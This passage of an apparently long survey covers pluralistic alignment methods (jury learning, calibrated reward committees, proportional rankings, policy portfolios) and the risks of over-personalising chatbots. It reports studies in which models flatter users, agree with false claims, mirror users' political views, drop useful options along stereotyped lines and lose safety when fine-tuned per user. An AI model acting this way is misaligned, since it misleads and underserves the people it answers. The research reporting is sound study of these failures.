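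The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's annotators and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. They changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments. This shows that a jury's composition affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. Filling many seats from a small group also reuses the same few annotators, so a systematic error in modelling them would affect every jury, and taking the median protects only against a few badly predicted jurors.

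Jury learning requires data on who made each judgement and which groups that person belongs to, and many preference datasets record neither. Its jurors also only rate texts, but a chatbot has to generate them.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build committees without identities or demographics. Their committee consists of $k$ reward functions $r_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1. Each member votes for whichever response it scores higher, so the share of the committee that prefers $y_1$ is the total weight of the members that vote for it:

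$$\hat p = \sum_{j\,:\; r_j(x,y_1)\, >\, r_j(x,y_2)} \alpha_j .$$

Let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$. The committee is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points between the committee and the population.

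In the chatbot example with three responses, the population splits 73 to 27 on two of the pairs and 79 to 21 on the third. If the three pairs are equally common, a committee of two members with opposite rankings and weights of 75% and 25% has an error of 0.0008, compared with 0.064 for a single reward that always matches the majority. The best weights differ from the true sizes of the types, which are 80% and 20%. The definition assumes that everyone has a fixed preference and reports it correctly, so careless choices count as support for the other side.

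Calibration depends only on how people split on each pair, so the method doesn't need to know whether the people who preferred brevity on one prompt also preferred it on another. Calibration therefore can't show which committee is the true one, and Halpern and colleagues accept any committee that matches the splits. In the population described earlier, half rank three responses a-b-c and half c-b-a. A committee with the rankings b-a-c and c-a-b is perfectly calibrated to this population, but if each member gives its top-ranked response, half of the answers will be b, which nobody in the population ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's choices between two responses does not guarantee matching their choices among more.

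### How many members a committee needs

Perfect calibration is possible in principle, since a committee could have one member for every person. For a single prompt with $m$ responses, $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ members are enough. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such a committee is NP-hard, even if developers know exactly how people split on every pair of responses. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time for every large case.

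The difficulty is recognising which splits a population can produce. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 90 to 10, no population of people with consistent rankings could have produced these results. Each person can agree with at most two of the three, so the three shares can add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.7. With many responses, there are too many constraints to check. The proof shows that a fast test for them would also solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

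Approximate calibration requires surprisingly few members. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people and weight them equally. For any pair, the committee's split is then the result of a poll of $k$ people, and its expected squared error is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one committee must do at least as well as the average, so $1/(4\varepsilon)$ members, rounded up, can achieve an error of $\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01, which is a typical gap of 10 points, takes 25 members, however many people, prompts and responses there are. Halving the gap to 5 points takes 100 members. The argument proves that such a committee exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it, because no developer knows anybody's complete preferences.

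### Training the members one at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add members in stages. They fit the first reward model to the share of annotators who preferred each response, without reducing the votes to a majority label. They then compute what the committee still gets wrong on each pair, $e = p - \hat p$, where $p$ is the observed share, and train the next member to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e - \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)^2\Big].$$

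After adding each member, they recompute all the weights. Every new member costs one more training run.

This loss depends on the order of the answers in a pair, so the procedure needs pairs in random order. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer detail and the first member always votes for the detailed answer. With the detailed answer first, $e$ is $-0.27$, and the loss pushes the new member towards the short answer. With the short answer first, $e$ is $+0.27$, and the loss pulls the predicted preference for the short answer down to 27%, which favours detail. If both orders are equally common, the combined target for the first response is $\tfrac12 + e$, and the new member correctly leans towards the short answer.

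The researchers trained eight committee members on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. They compared the committee's error on new prompts with the lowest error that any single reward could reach by choosing one winner per pair. Committees of two to four members beat this limit on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six members.

The limit favors the single reward in one respect, because it picks each winner after seeing the votes. But on some datasets, a committee can easily beat it without learning anything about people. A committee of two equally weighted members that disagree on every pair always predicts an even split. Its error is lower than the limit whenever the average majority share is below 75%, by exactly 0.75 minus that share.

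| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Lead of an even split over the best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM (votes by reward models) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | -0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | -0.09 |

Beating the limit on MultiPref is thus weak evidence that the committee has learned what divides people. The result on Reddit TL;DR is more convincing, though it comes from the smallest dataset. The measured errors include noise from having few votes on each pair. If the true split is 73 to 27 and four people vote, even a perfectly calibrated committee will show an error of about 0.05. This noise adds the same amount to every committee's expected error, so it doesn't change which one is best.

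Halpern and colleagues tested whether the members differed by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly distinct, and most alike on Reddit TL;DR. The printed examples suggest that the differences are mainly in style. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members' top-ranked answers were all cautious but varied in length and emphasis. These answers were selected from existing responses, and a policy trained on each reward might diverge further.

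### Removing extreme members

A calibrated committee may include a member whose views almost everybody rejects. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score $\Phi$, the probability that a member and a random person disagree about a random pair. A member is an outlier if

$$\Phi > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score any reward could have and $\beta \ge 2$ is a number the developer chooses (unrelated to the KL penalty). They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the committee's weight, and that a committee without them can be calibrated to within $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1)\big)^2$.

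With an error of 0.01 and $\beta = 11$, the threshold for outliers is $11\,\Phi_{\min} + 1.2$. A probability can't exceed 1, so no member can be an outlier, and the 10% limit on outliers' weight is trivial. The bound of $(0.1 + 0.1)^2 = 0.04$ on the error after removal is still useful, because it applies to removing any members with up to 10% of the weight. Removing them changes the committee's split on any pair by at most 10 points, so a typical gap of 10 points grows to at most 20.

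Better calibration would not always help, because the theorem limits extreme members only in populations that already mostly agree. At $\beta = 11$, the threshold can be below 1 only if some reward agrees with people in more than 91% of comparisons. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best reward disagrees with people at least 37% of the time.

The score also can't distinguish a noisy member from one that represents a minority. Suppose 92% of users always want detail, 8% always want brevity, and nobody makes mistakes. The member that represents the 8% disagrees with a random person 92% of the time. A member that ranks responses at random disagrees only 50% of the time, so pruning would remove the minority's member first. The calibration error would then rise from 0 to 0.0064, still within the target of 0.01.

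Testing the pruned committee on new pairs wouldn't show whether the 92 to 8 split reflects a real difference in preferences, because careless clicking could produce the same split. Asking the same people repeated questions could, but that requires knowing who gave each answer, and the method doesn't use identities. Pruning is meant to remove extreme members because they might endorse behaviour most people would strongly reject. But $\Phi$ measures how often a member disagrees, not how much harm its choices would do. A member that merely prefers short answers can score higher than one that shares the majority's taste in everything except instructions for violence.

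### Proportional seats

Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee any particular group a seat. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such guarantees in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*. They compress $n$ people's complete rankings of the same options into $k$ rankings, one per seat. They define three notions of proportionality, and each must hold for every whole number $t$ from 1 to $k$.

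- Positional proportionality: if at least $t \cdot n/k$ people place an option among their top $\ell$, at least $t$ members must do so too, for every $\ell$.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least $t \cdot n/k$ people rank one option above another, at least $t$ members must do so too.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least $t \cdot n/k$ people have the same set of options at the top, in any order, at least $t$ members must have that set at the top.

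In their example, four voters rank three options and the committee has two seats, so any view shared by two voters earns a seat. Two voters rank the options a-b-c, one b-c-a and one c-a-b.

| Committee | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-c-b and c-b-a | Yes | No | No |
| b-a-c and c-a-b | No | Yes | No |
| a-b-c and b-a-c | No | No | Yes |
| a-b-c and c-a-b | Yes | Yes | Yes |

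The committee in the second row gets every comparison right, but none of its members has a as their favourite, although half of the voters like a best. The committee in the third row respects the two voters who agree on their top options, but none of its members puts c above a, although the other two voters do. A committee can therefore meet one notion without meeting the others, though the committee in the last row meets all three.

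The positional notion and the one for solid coalitions can each be met for any set of rankings, and Halpern and colleagues give fast algorithms for both. Pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. For any committee size of at least two, and any population with at least two more people than seats, there are rankings for which no committee satisfies it. When the options lie on a line and people prefer those nearer their own ideal, as they might with answer length, pairwise proportionality is always possible, and one committee can satisfy all three notions. The impossibility is consistent with the existence of small calibrated committees, because calibration limits only the average error, while pairwise proportionality must hold for every pair.

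It may also be impossible to build a proportional committee by choosing real people's rankings. In one example with four voters, six options and two seats, no choice of two voters satisfies any of the three notions.

All three notions imply the same threshold. With five seats, a view needs the support of 20% of people to be guaranteed a seat. The 8% who want brevity would need a committee of at least 13 for that guarantee. The notion for solid coalitions also requires a group's members to agree on the same set of top options, so a large group united only by what it dislikes is not guaranteed a seat. Applying any of these notions to a chatbot would require complete rankings of a shared list of responses, but typical preference data contain only a few comparisons per person.

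### Portfolios for every weighting

If developers already know the objectives on which users differ, they can choose a committee without knowing how common each preference is. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, assume $d$ given reward functions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and describe a user by non-negative weights $w$ on them that sum to 1. The value of a policy to that user is

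$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - f(\pi),$$

where $f$ is a penalty for departing from the starting model. They look for a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains, for every possible $w$, one whose value is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the best achievable value, minus a constant $\delta$.

The PALM algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a policy for a grid point only if the existing policies might not be good enough there. It can often tell without training that they are good enough, because the best achievable value at weights between two points can't exceed the straight line between the best values at those points. Suppose the best value is 10 when only helpfulness counts and 6 when only harmlessness counts. At equal weights, no policy can score above 8, so if an existing policy already scores 7.8 there, another training run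 could gain at most 0.2. At the end, the algorithm removes redundant policies.

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies trained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

The portfolios are much smaller than the proven limit. If a loss of up to 20% plus a constant is allowed, that limit is roughly 560 policies for two objectives and more than 230,000 for three. In tests on new weights, PALM's worst losses were generally smaller than those of equally large portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM trained more policies than it kept.

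Choosing policies with evenly spaced weights can waste a place in the committee, because two of them may give nearly the same answers. In the safety task, Kim and colleagues compared answers to a question about killing rabbits for fun. The policy with equal weights on the two objectives gave nearly the same answer as one with all its weight on the second. PALM instead selected weights of 70% and 30%, which produced a noticeably different answer.

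The guarantee covers every weighting, so the portfolio has a suitable policy even for a user whose priorities nobody else shares. But the guarantee extends only to the given objectives. If none of them measures humour, the portfolio may contain nothing for people who mainly want jokes. Weights also can't be negative, so if brevity is an objective, another objective must reward detail for the portfolio to serve people who want long answers.

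### Showing several answers

If users see several answers and choose one, a single policy can also serve the same purpose as a committee. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that for any $k$ there is a policy with the following guarantee. If a random user compares $k$ answers drawn from the policy with any one competing answer, then with probability at least $k/(k+1)$ the user will like one of the $k$ at least as much as the competitor. This lower bound is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

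The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player submits a policy, and a player wins if a random user prefers its answer to all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, so each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching policies, so no competing answer can beat $k$ draws from the shared policy more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No method can guarantee a lower rate in general, because users who are indifferent between all answers and choose at random will pick the competitor's $1/(k+1)$ of the time whatever the developer does.

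Nash learning, which trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons, gives the best guarantee for a single answer, but sampling more answers from that policy may not help. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another, ten draws produce ten copies of the first, and 49% of users still prefer the other.

If the chatbot's 80/20 users see two answers and choose between them without error, the game's equilibrium policy gives the detailed answer two thirds of the time. The two answers are drawn independently and often have the same style, so the majority sees its preferred style 89% of the time and the minority 56%. Always showing one answer of each style would satisfy everybody, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because training a model to produce whole sets of answers is much harder and departs from standard practice.

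A policy designed for several answers is a poor choice for an interface that shows one. If developers train it for $k$ answers and show a smaller number $\ell$, the guarantee falls to $\ell/(k+1)$. A policy trained for four answers has a guarantee of only 20% when one is shown. Training is also an open problem for $k > 1$, since there is no general proof that having the policy play against itself reaches the equilibrium.

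### Ways to deploy a committee

The table compares five ways to use a committee of $k$ members. The third column gives the share of the chatbot's users who would get the style they want if the committee had one member per style, weighted 80% and 20%.

| Method | Answers generated per request | Users who get their preferred style |
|---|---|---|
| Show every member's answer | $k$ | 100%, after reading both |
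| Combine the answers into one | $k$, plus the combined answer | Depends on the combination |
| Let the user choose a member | 1 | 100%, if users choose correctly |
| Pick a member at random by weight | 1 | 68% |
| Let the members vote | $k$, plus scoring | 80% |

Halpern and colleagues propose the first four and relate them to the three senses of pluralism, but do not test them on users. All five require developers to store the members. Eight full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 128 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

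Showing every member's answer suits brainstorming and open-ended advice, but it gives users more to read, which is especially annoying for those who wanted a short answer. The extra reading is wasted if the members differ only in wording, and an answer from a member with 2% of the weight can look as well supported as one from a member with 60%. Combining the answers reduces the reading but requires another model, which may omit the minority's point or obscure a real conflict. Some differences can't be reconciled in one answer, such as whether to include the details.

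Letting users choose a member takes little compute, and developers could offer a PALM portfolio as a menu of presets. But learned members have no names, and a user can't tell from a set of weights how a policy will behave. Kim and colleagues point out that a person who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may still dislike the policy trained with those weights. Example answers would be a better guide than the weights. A system could also choose for the user, but it would then have to infer the user's type from a few choices, which is difficult.

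Random selection keeps a population's answers varied, which is useful for stories or images. For advice, it makes the quality of the answer depend on which member is drawn, and drawing a new member for every message could change the chatbot's manner mid-conversation. It also gives extreme members influence, because a member with 2% of the weight would answer one request in fifty without any check from the other members.

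Voting prevents this, and it suits decisions that need a single outcome, such as whether to remove a comment. But a permanent majority of members wins every vote, so the 20% would be no better off than under a single majority policy. Votes can also form a cycle with no overall winner. A maximal lottery, the randomised rule behind Nash learning, can resolve such a cycle. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect this rule but near-copies can, which is a problem when the candidates are a language model's paraphrases.

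The paper that proposed pairwise calibration doesn't always recommend a committee for highly contested or sensitive questions. It says a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, although refusing too often makes a system less useful and apparently neutral wording can carry its own bias.

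## Serving minorities without over-personalising

Developers who fit preference types have to decide how many to use. If there are too few, a minority is merged into a larger group and gets that group's answers. If there are too many, each type has little data, and in the extreme case, a chatbot that learns only from one person's choices can do little except repeat that person's tastes and opinions. This is one form of over-personalisation, which means adapting to a user when the answer should not depend on the user, or adapting so much that it harms the user's knowledge or interests.

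### How much data a small type has

Suppose 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each. A type that makes up 3% of them has 30 members, who supply only 600 of the 20,000 comparisons. Most of those 600 won't test what sets the type apart. If its members differ from other people only in wanting short answers, and three of each person's comparisons test this, then 90 of the 600 are useful.

Assignment errors reduce it further. With the reward gap of 2 used in earlier examples, an annotator has to pick the short answer all three times before the odds favour assigning them to the 3% type. About 20 of the type's 30 members will do so, along with one or two of the other 970 annotators. The other 10 or so members look more like majority users who made a mistake.

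A separate model can still be worthwhile. The standard error of an estimated reward gap is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a person picks the answer they prefer. For 90 correctly assigned comparisons and $p = 0.88$, it is about 0.33. A single model for everybody would estimate a gap of 1.8 in favour of detail, which is wrong by 3.8 for people whose true gap is 2 in the other direction. But suppose the 3% merely liked detail a little less than everybody else, with a gap of 1.8 instead of 2. The shared model would then be off by only 0.2, and a separate one, with a typical error of 0.3, would serve them worse. The right number of types therefore depends on how strongly groups disagree as well as on their size, whereas the threshold for a committee seat depends on size alone.

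At the other extreme, each user gets a separate model, fitted to three comparisons about length. In 68% of cases, all three choices will favour the same style. A model fitted to those choices alone would predict that the user always prefers that style.

### One reward model per user

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes this extreme among the eight methods it compares, using Llama-2-7B. Two of its three datasets are synthetic. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and in Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. The third dataset contains choices by the five most active Reddit TL;DR annotators.

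One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. A single reward model failed this user, and a separate model recovered the user's preferences. The method with the best average accuracy, called personalised reward modelling, only partly did so. It trains one model to maximise

$$\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) + (1-\alpha)\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0),$$

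where $u$ is the actual user and $u_0$ a generic one. The generic term lets users with little data borrow from everybody else, but it also pulls them towards the majority, which probably explains the partial failure. On average, the method was up to 6% more accurate than separate models, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose it without noticing what the minority user had lost. In their summary, Dong and colleagues rate VPL as able to adapt to new users but not as fair to minority ones.

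Separate models also had a drawback. The researchers took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it for individual users. On the two synthetic datasets, it became better at predicting those users' choices, but its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench fell by up to 20%, a loss the researchers call the personalisation tax. The users in P-SOUPS differed only in expertise, informativeness and style, so none of them had asked for less safety. The loss was a side effect of training, but personalising may not have caused it, because the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on pooled choices from the same narrow data might have done similar damage.

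On Reddit TL;DR, fine-tuning did little harm and brought little benefit. Dong and colleagues attribute the small benefit to limited "room for personalisation", the gap between a shared model's accuracy and users' own consistency. The majority vote already matches each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time. If people are at most 90% consistent, which the researchers consider likely, even perfect personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points. Estimating this gap is a useful check before fitting any types.

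### Agreeing with the user

Most of the evidence on over-personalisation comes from studies that put a description of the user, or a record of past conversations, into an ordinary chatbot's prompt. Dong and colleagues did train personalised reward models, but they measured the tax for individual users. Nobody appears to have fitted a handful of latent types, trained a policy on them and then measured over-personalisation. The prompt-based studies can show what language models tend to do with information about a user, but their percentages don't apply to a policy conditioned on latent types.

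In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. They generated 3,298 messages, each tailored to one of 953 invented personas and containing a claim labelled false, contested or unverifiable. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without extra context, and a language model graded the answers. The grader agreed with the human majority on 92% of the 299 answers checked. The table shows how much each kind of context changed the rate of inappropriate agreement (a token is a word or part of a word).

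| Context before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of questions on science, mathematics and coding | -1.45 |
| Conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the science questions | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a matching conversation | +3.53 |

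A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by roughly a third, from about 22% without any context. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The tone of the message mattered more than the profile. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose author seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the author seemed open to it.

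The personas were synthetic, with messages designed to invite agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied 38 real users, students at American colleges who sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers gave models this history, or a memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal conflicts described on Reddit. They counted how often the answer found no fault with the person asking. With a memory profile, the rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with real conversations (25%) and also with synthetic ones unrelated to the user (15%), so some of the effect comes from long context of any kind.

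Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those views correctly. In the Meta study, too, only a matching profile had much effect. If type-conditioned policies behave the same way, inferring a user's type more accurately will also increase the risk of telling users what they already think.

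### Irrelevant details and missing options

Over-personalisation can also spoil an answer even when there is no disagreement to suppress. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish irrelevance and repetition from excessive agreement. For instance, an assistant that knows its user likes cooking should not bring up food when asked about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. They wrote 1,700 test questions around 20 users and tested six models with each of four memory systems and with none. Memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Systems that summarised users or organised facts about them tended to do worse than simple retrieval of past messages. But the comparison favours models without memory, because they have no stored facts about the user to bring up.

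*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher figures for 18 models. In the median model, memories from one area of life intruded on an unrelated question in 53% of cases, and a stored belief distorted the answer in 97.8%. The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures, and they counted a case as failed if one answer in three was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often a deployed chatbot fails. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of the intrusion cases, while one version of Qwen3 failed in 91%.

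The most worrying result for minorities is that personalisation can make a model leave out useful options. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, introduced PRISK, a benchmark that varies a user's profile and retrieved memories separately. For 100 requests for advice, they listed the options useful to each of 50 personas and measured how many of these a model offered over repeated answers. GPT-5.4 offered 87% of the useful options without personal information, 66% with memories and 34% with a profile. The missing options varied with the persona's gender, age and health, often along stereotyped lines. Users can't easily notice these omissions, since everything in the answer may be true and sensible.

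Wang and colleagues report that, across 13 models, scores fell by an average of 45.9% for avoiding irrelevant personal details, 41.7% for covering useful options and 61.7% for resisting excessive agreement. The user profile caused most of these declines. It also lowered accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 4.3%, although the correct answers did not depend on the user. However, people's ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion, and users may sometimes want a shorter list chosen for them.

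These benchmarks rely heavily on language models as judges, which may be unreliable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained to rate personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and that the stronger language-model judges did no better. Human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. In the PRISK study, people endorsed the judge's verdicts 84% to 90% of the time, but they were checking its scores and reasons, which may have swayed them. The Meta study measures something narrower, whether an answer challenged a claim that needed challenging, and is probably less exposed to this problem.

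### Agreement in the training data

A trained type learns its preferences from preference data, so it matters whether annotators reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how much the responses in three datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

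| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference is harmless because it appears where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also used different judges. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who imagined they had written the request, Chatbot Arena collected votes from its own users, and, to study diverse values, Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries.

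Such averages could hide types. If one fifth of HH-RLHF's annotators produced the whole difference and the rest had no preference, the difference among that fifth would be 53 points. A single reward would dilute their preference for agreement, but a mixture model could represent it as a type, and a policy conditioned on that type would then flatter the people who reward flattery. This is only a possibility, because the Meta study doesn't separate annotators.

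Another of its experiments comes closer to training on a type's values. The researchers had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to score well under rules that either promoted or opposed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules promoted the value and 36.9% when they opposed it. The difference went in this direction for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The policy trained for a type that values kindness might therefore avoid correcting people, depending on how the developers turn kindness into a reward.

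### A floor under every type

An obvious protection is a set of rules that no type can override. Let $s(x,y)$ be a safety score from one model shared by all types, and let $c$ be the lowest acceptable score. Developers can train each type's policy to maximise its own reward, with the usual penalty, while allowing only responses for which

$$s(x,y) \ge c.$$

Simply adding $s$ to the reward gives weaker protection. If a harmful response scores 3 points lower on safety but a type's reward model rates it 5 points higher, its total is still 2 points higher. Types with very consistent choices have larger fitted reward gaps between responses, so the same safety term would block harmful responses for some types and not others.

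Dong and colleagues started from a safe model, and fine-tuning eroded its safety. This personalisation tax suggests that starting from a safe model is not enough. The shared model has to stay separate and check what each policy produces. This should catch clear violations, including harmful answers that a policy has learned to give only to vulnerable users. It would not catch missing options, because a list that omits something for one type of user looks acceptable when a safety model evaluates it alone. To find these omissions, developers would have to compare the answers that different types get to the same question.

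Rules in a prompt are easier to test than a separate safety model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several such rules on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced the failures but also stopped it from using helpful memories. A prompt refined by trial and error struck a better balance. It told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

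### Style but not facts

Letting types affect how a chatbot writes, but not what it presents as true, would fit the example of detailed and short answers well. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for stored memories. A user's preference for a city should influence travel advice, but not an answer about which city is the capital. In a preliminary test, adding a mistaken memory before a factual question reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers that followed the mistake from 24.3% to 52.3%.

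The boundary between style and content is hard to enforce because changing a model's style can also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who adapt only the tone to each preference type would still have to check factual accuracy separately for each one.

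Some choices, such as which facts to include, concern neither style nor accuracy. An answer for a primary school pupil omits facts that a doctoral student needs. In the college admissions example, an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant contains no false statements, so a rule against changing facts would permit the omission. To prevent it, developers would need a further rule that keeps some information in the answer even when users of a given type would prefer not to read it.

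### Falling back on the population

When a system is unsure of a user's type, it can use the average reward over the types, weighted by the user's responsibilities:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k \gamma_{uk}\, r_k(x,y).$$

Before a user has made any choices, the responsibilities equal the mixture weights, so the user's reward is the population's average. As the user makes more choices, the reward moves towards that of one type. MRM, the method of Cai and colleagues, has a similar fallback because every new user starts from the same shared weights.

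The fallback favours the majority, however, because the population's average mostly reflects the majority's preferences. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone detailed answers until it is at least 90% sure that a user belongs to the type that wants short ones. The table shows how long these users wait for short answers if their reward gap is 2.

| Share of users who want short answers | Lead of short over detailed choices needed | Average number of comparisons |
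|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 3 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 4 | 5.3 |

These waits are short because the preference is strong and every comparison tests it. With a gap of 0.5, a member of the 3% type would need about 49 comparisons, more than many users would ever make.

Developers could personalise sooner by using data from similar users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, mention grouping like-minded people as one answer to missing data, but warn that guessing someone's values from a few signals is a form of profiling. Relying on similar users may also work poorly. When Dong and colleagues gave each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, it was only marginally better than one shared model. A method that had learned from many users how to adapt to new ones did much better with 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user.

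Fallback also does little to reduce mirroring. It guards against assigning users to the wrong type, but in the studies by Bhattacharjee and Jain the pull towards a user's views was strongest when the information about the user was correct, so a system that has identified a user's type with certainty is the most able to mirror that user.

Very strict thresholds do reduce mirroring, but they also make the model worse at using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only memories whose text closely resembled the question. At its strictest setting, the filter in effect turned personalisation off. Failures caused by stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use helpful memories properly rose from 20% to 97%.

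### Letting users see and change their type

Showing people their inferred type would let them correct mistakes. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest how common these might be. After two weeks of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 described the political views of only 45% of the students in their study at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%. Kirk and colleagues object to systems that place people in categories without their consent, and Wang and colleagues call for systems to disclose when they use personal information and to let people opt out of its use or delete it.

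Control of this kind could be powerful. In PRISK, when the preference stated in a profile was reversed, 94.8% of answers to questions calling for a neutral view switched to the opposite side. One edit would therefore correct a mistaken profile. But this also means the answers were following the profile on questions where they should have ignored it, and letting users edit the profile would not solve that problem.

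Letting users choose their latent type is simple, because the policy already takes the type as an input. Describing the types to users is as hard as describing committee members, and a label such as "prefers reassurance" could mislead. Some people would also choose a type that always agrees with them, which may be acceptable for tone but not for questions about whether two medicines are safe together. Deletion is also difficult, because erasing a user vector doesn't remove the influence of that user's comparisons on the shared reward model. Kirk and colleagues note that it is unclear how people could enforce a right to be forgotten against such a model.

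None of these studies tested whether people get better answers when they can see and edit their type. This would be fairly easy to test, and the experiment should measure accuracy as well as satisfaction, because users may be happiest with answers that don't correct their mistakes.

### Bounds on personalisation

Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-tier policy framework that combines several of these remedies. Lower tiers cannot override higher ones.

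| Tier | Who decides | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The law, with the model's provider responsible for enforcement | Responses that are very likely to be illegal | No threats of violence, whoever asks |
| Two | The provider of the model or of the application built on it | Further restrictions and requirements | Several viewpoints on contentious topics |
| Three | The user | Everything the first two tiers leave open | A sarcastic tone |

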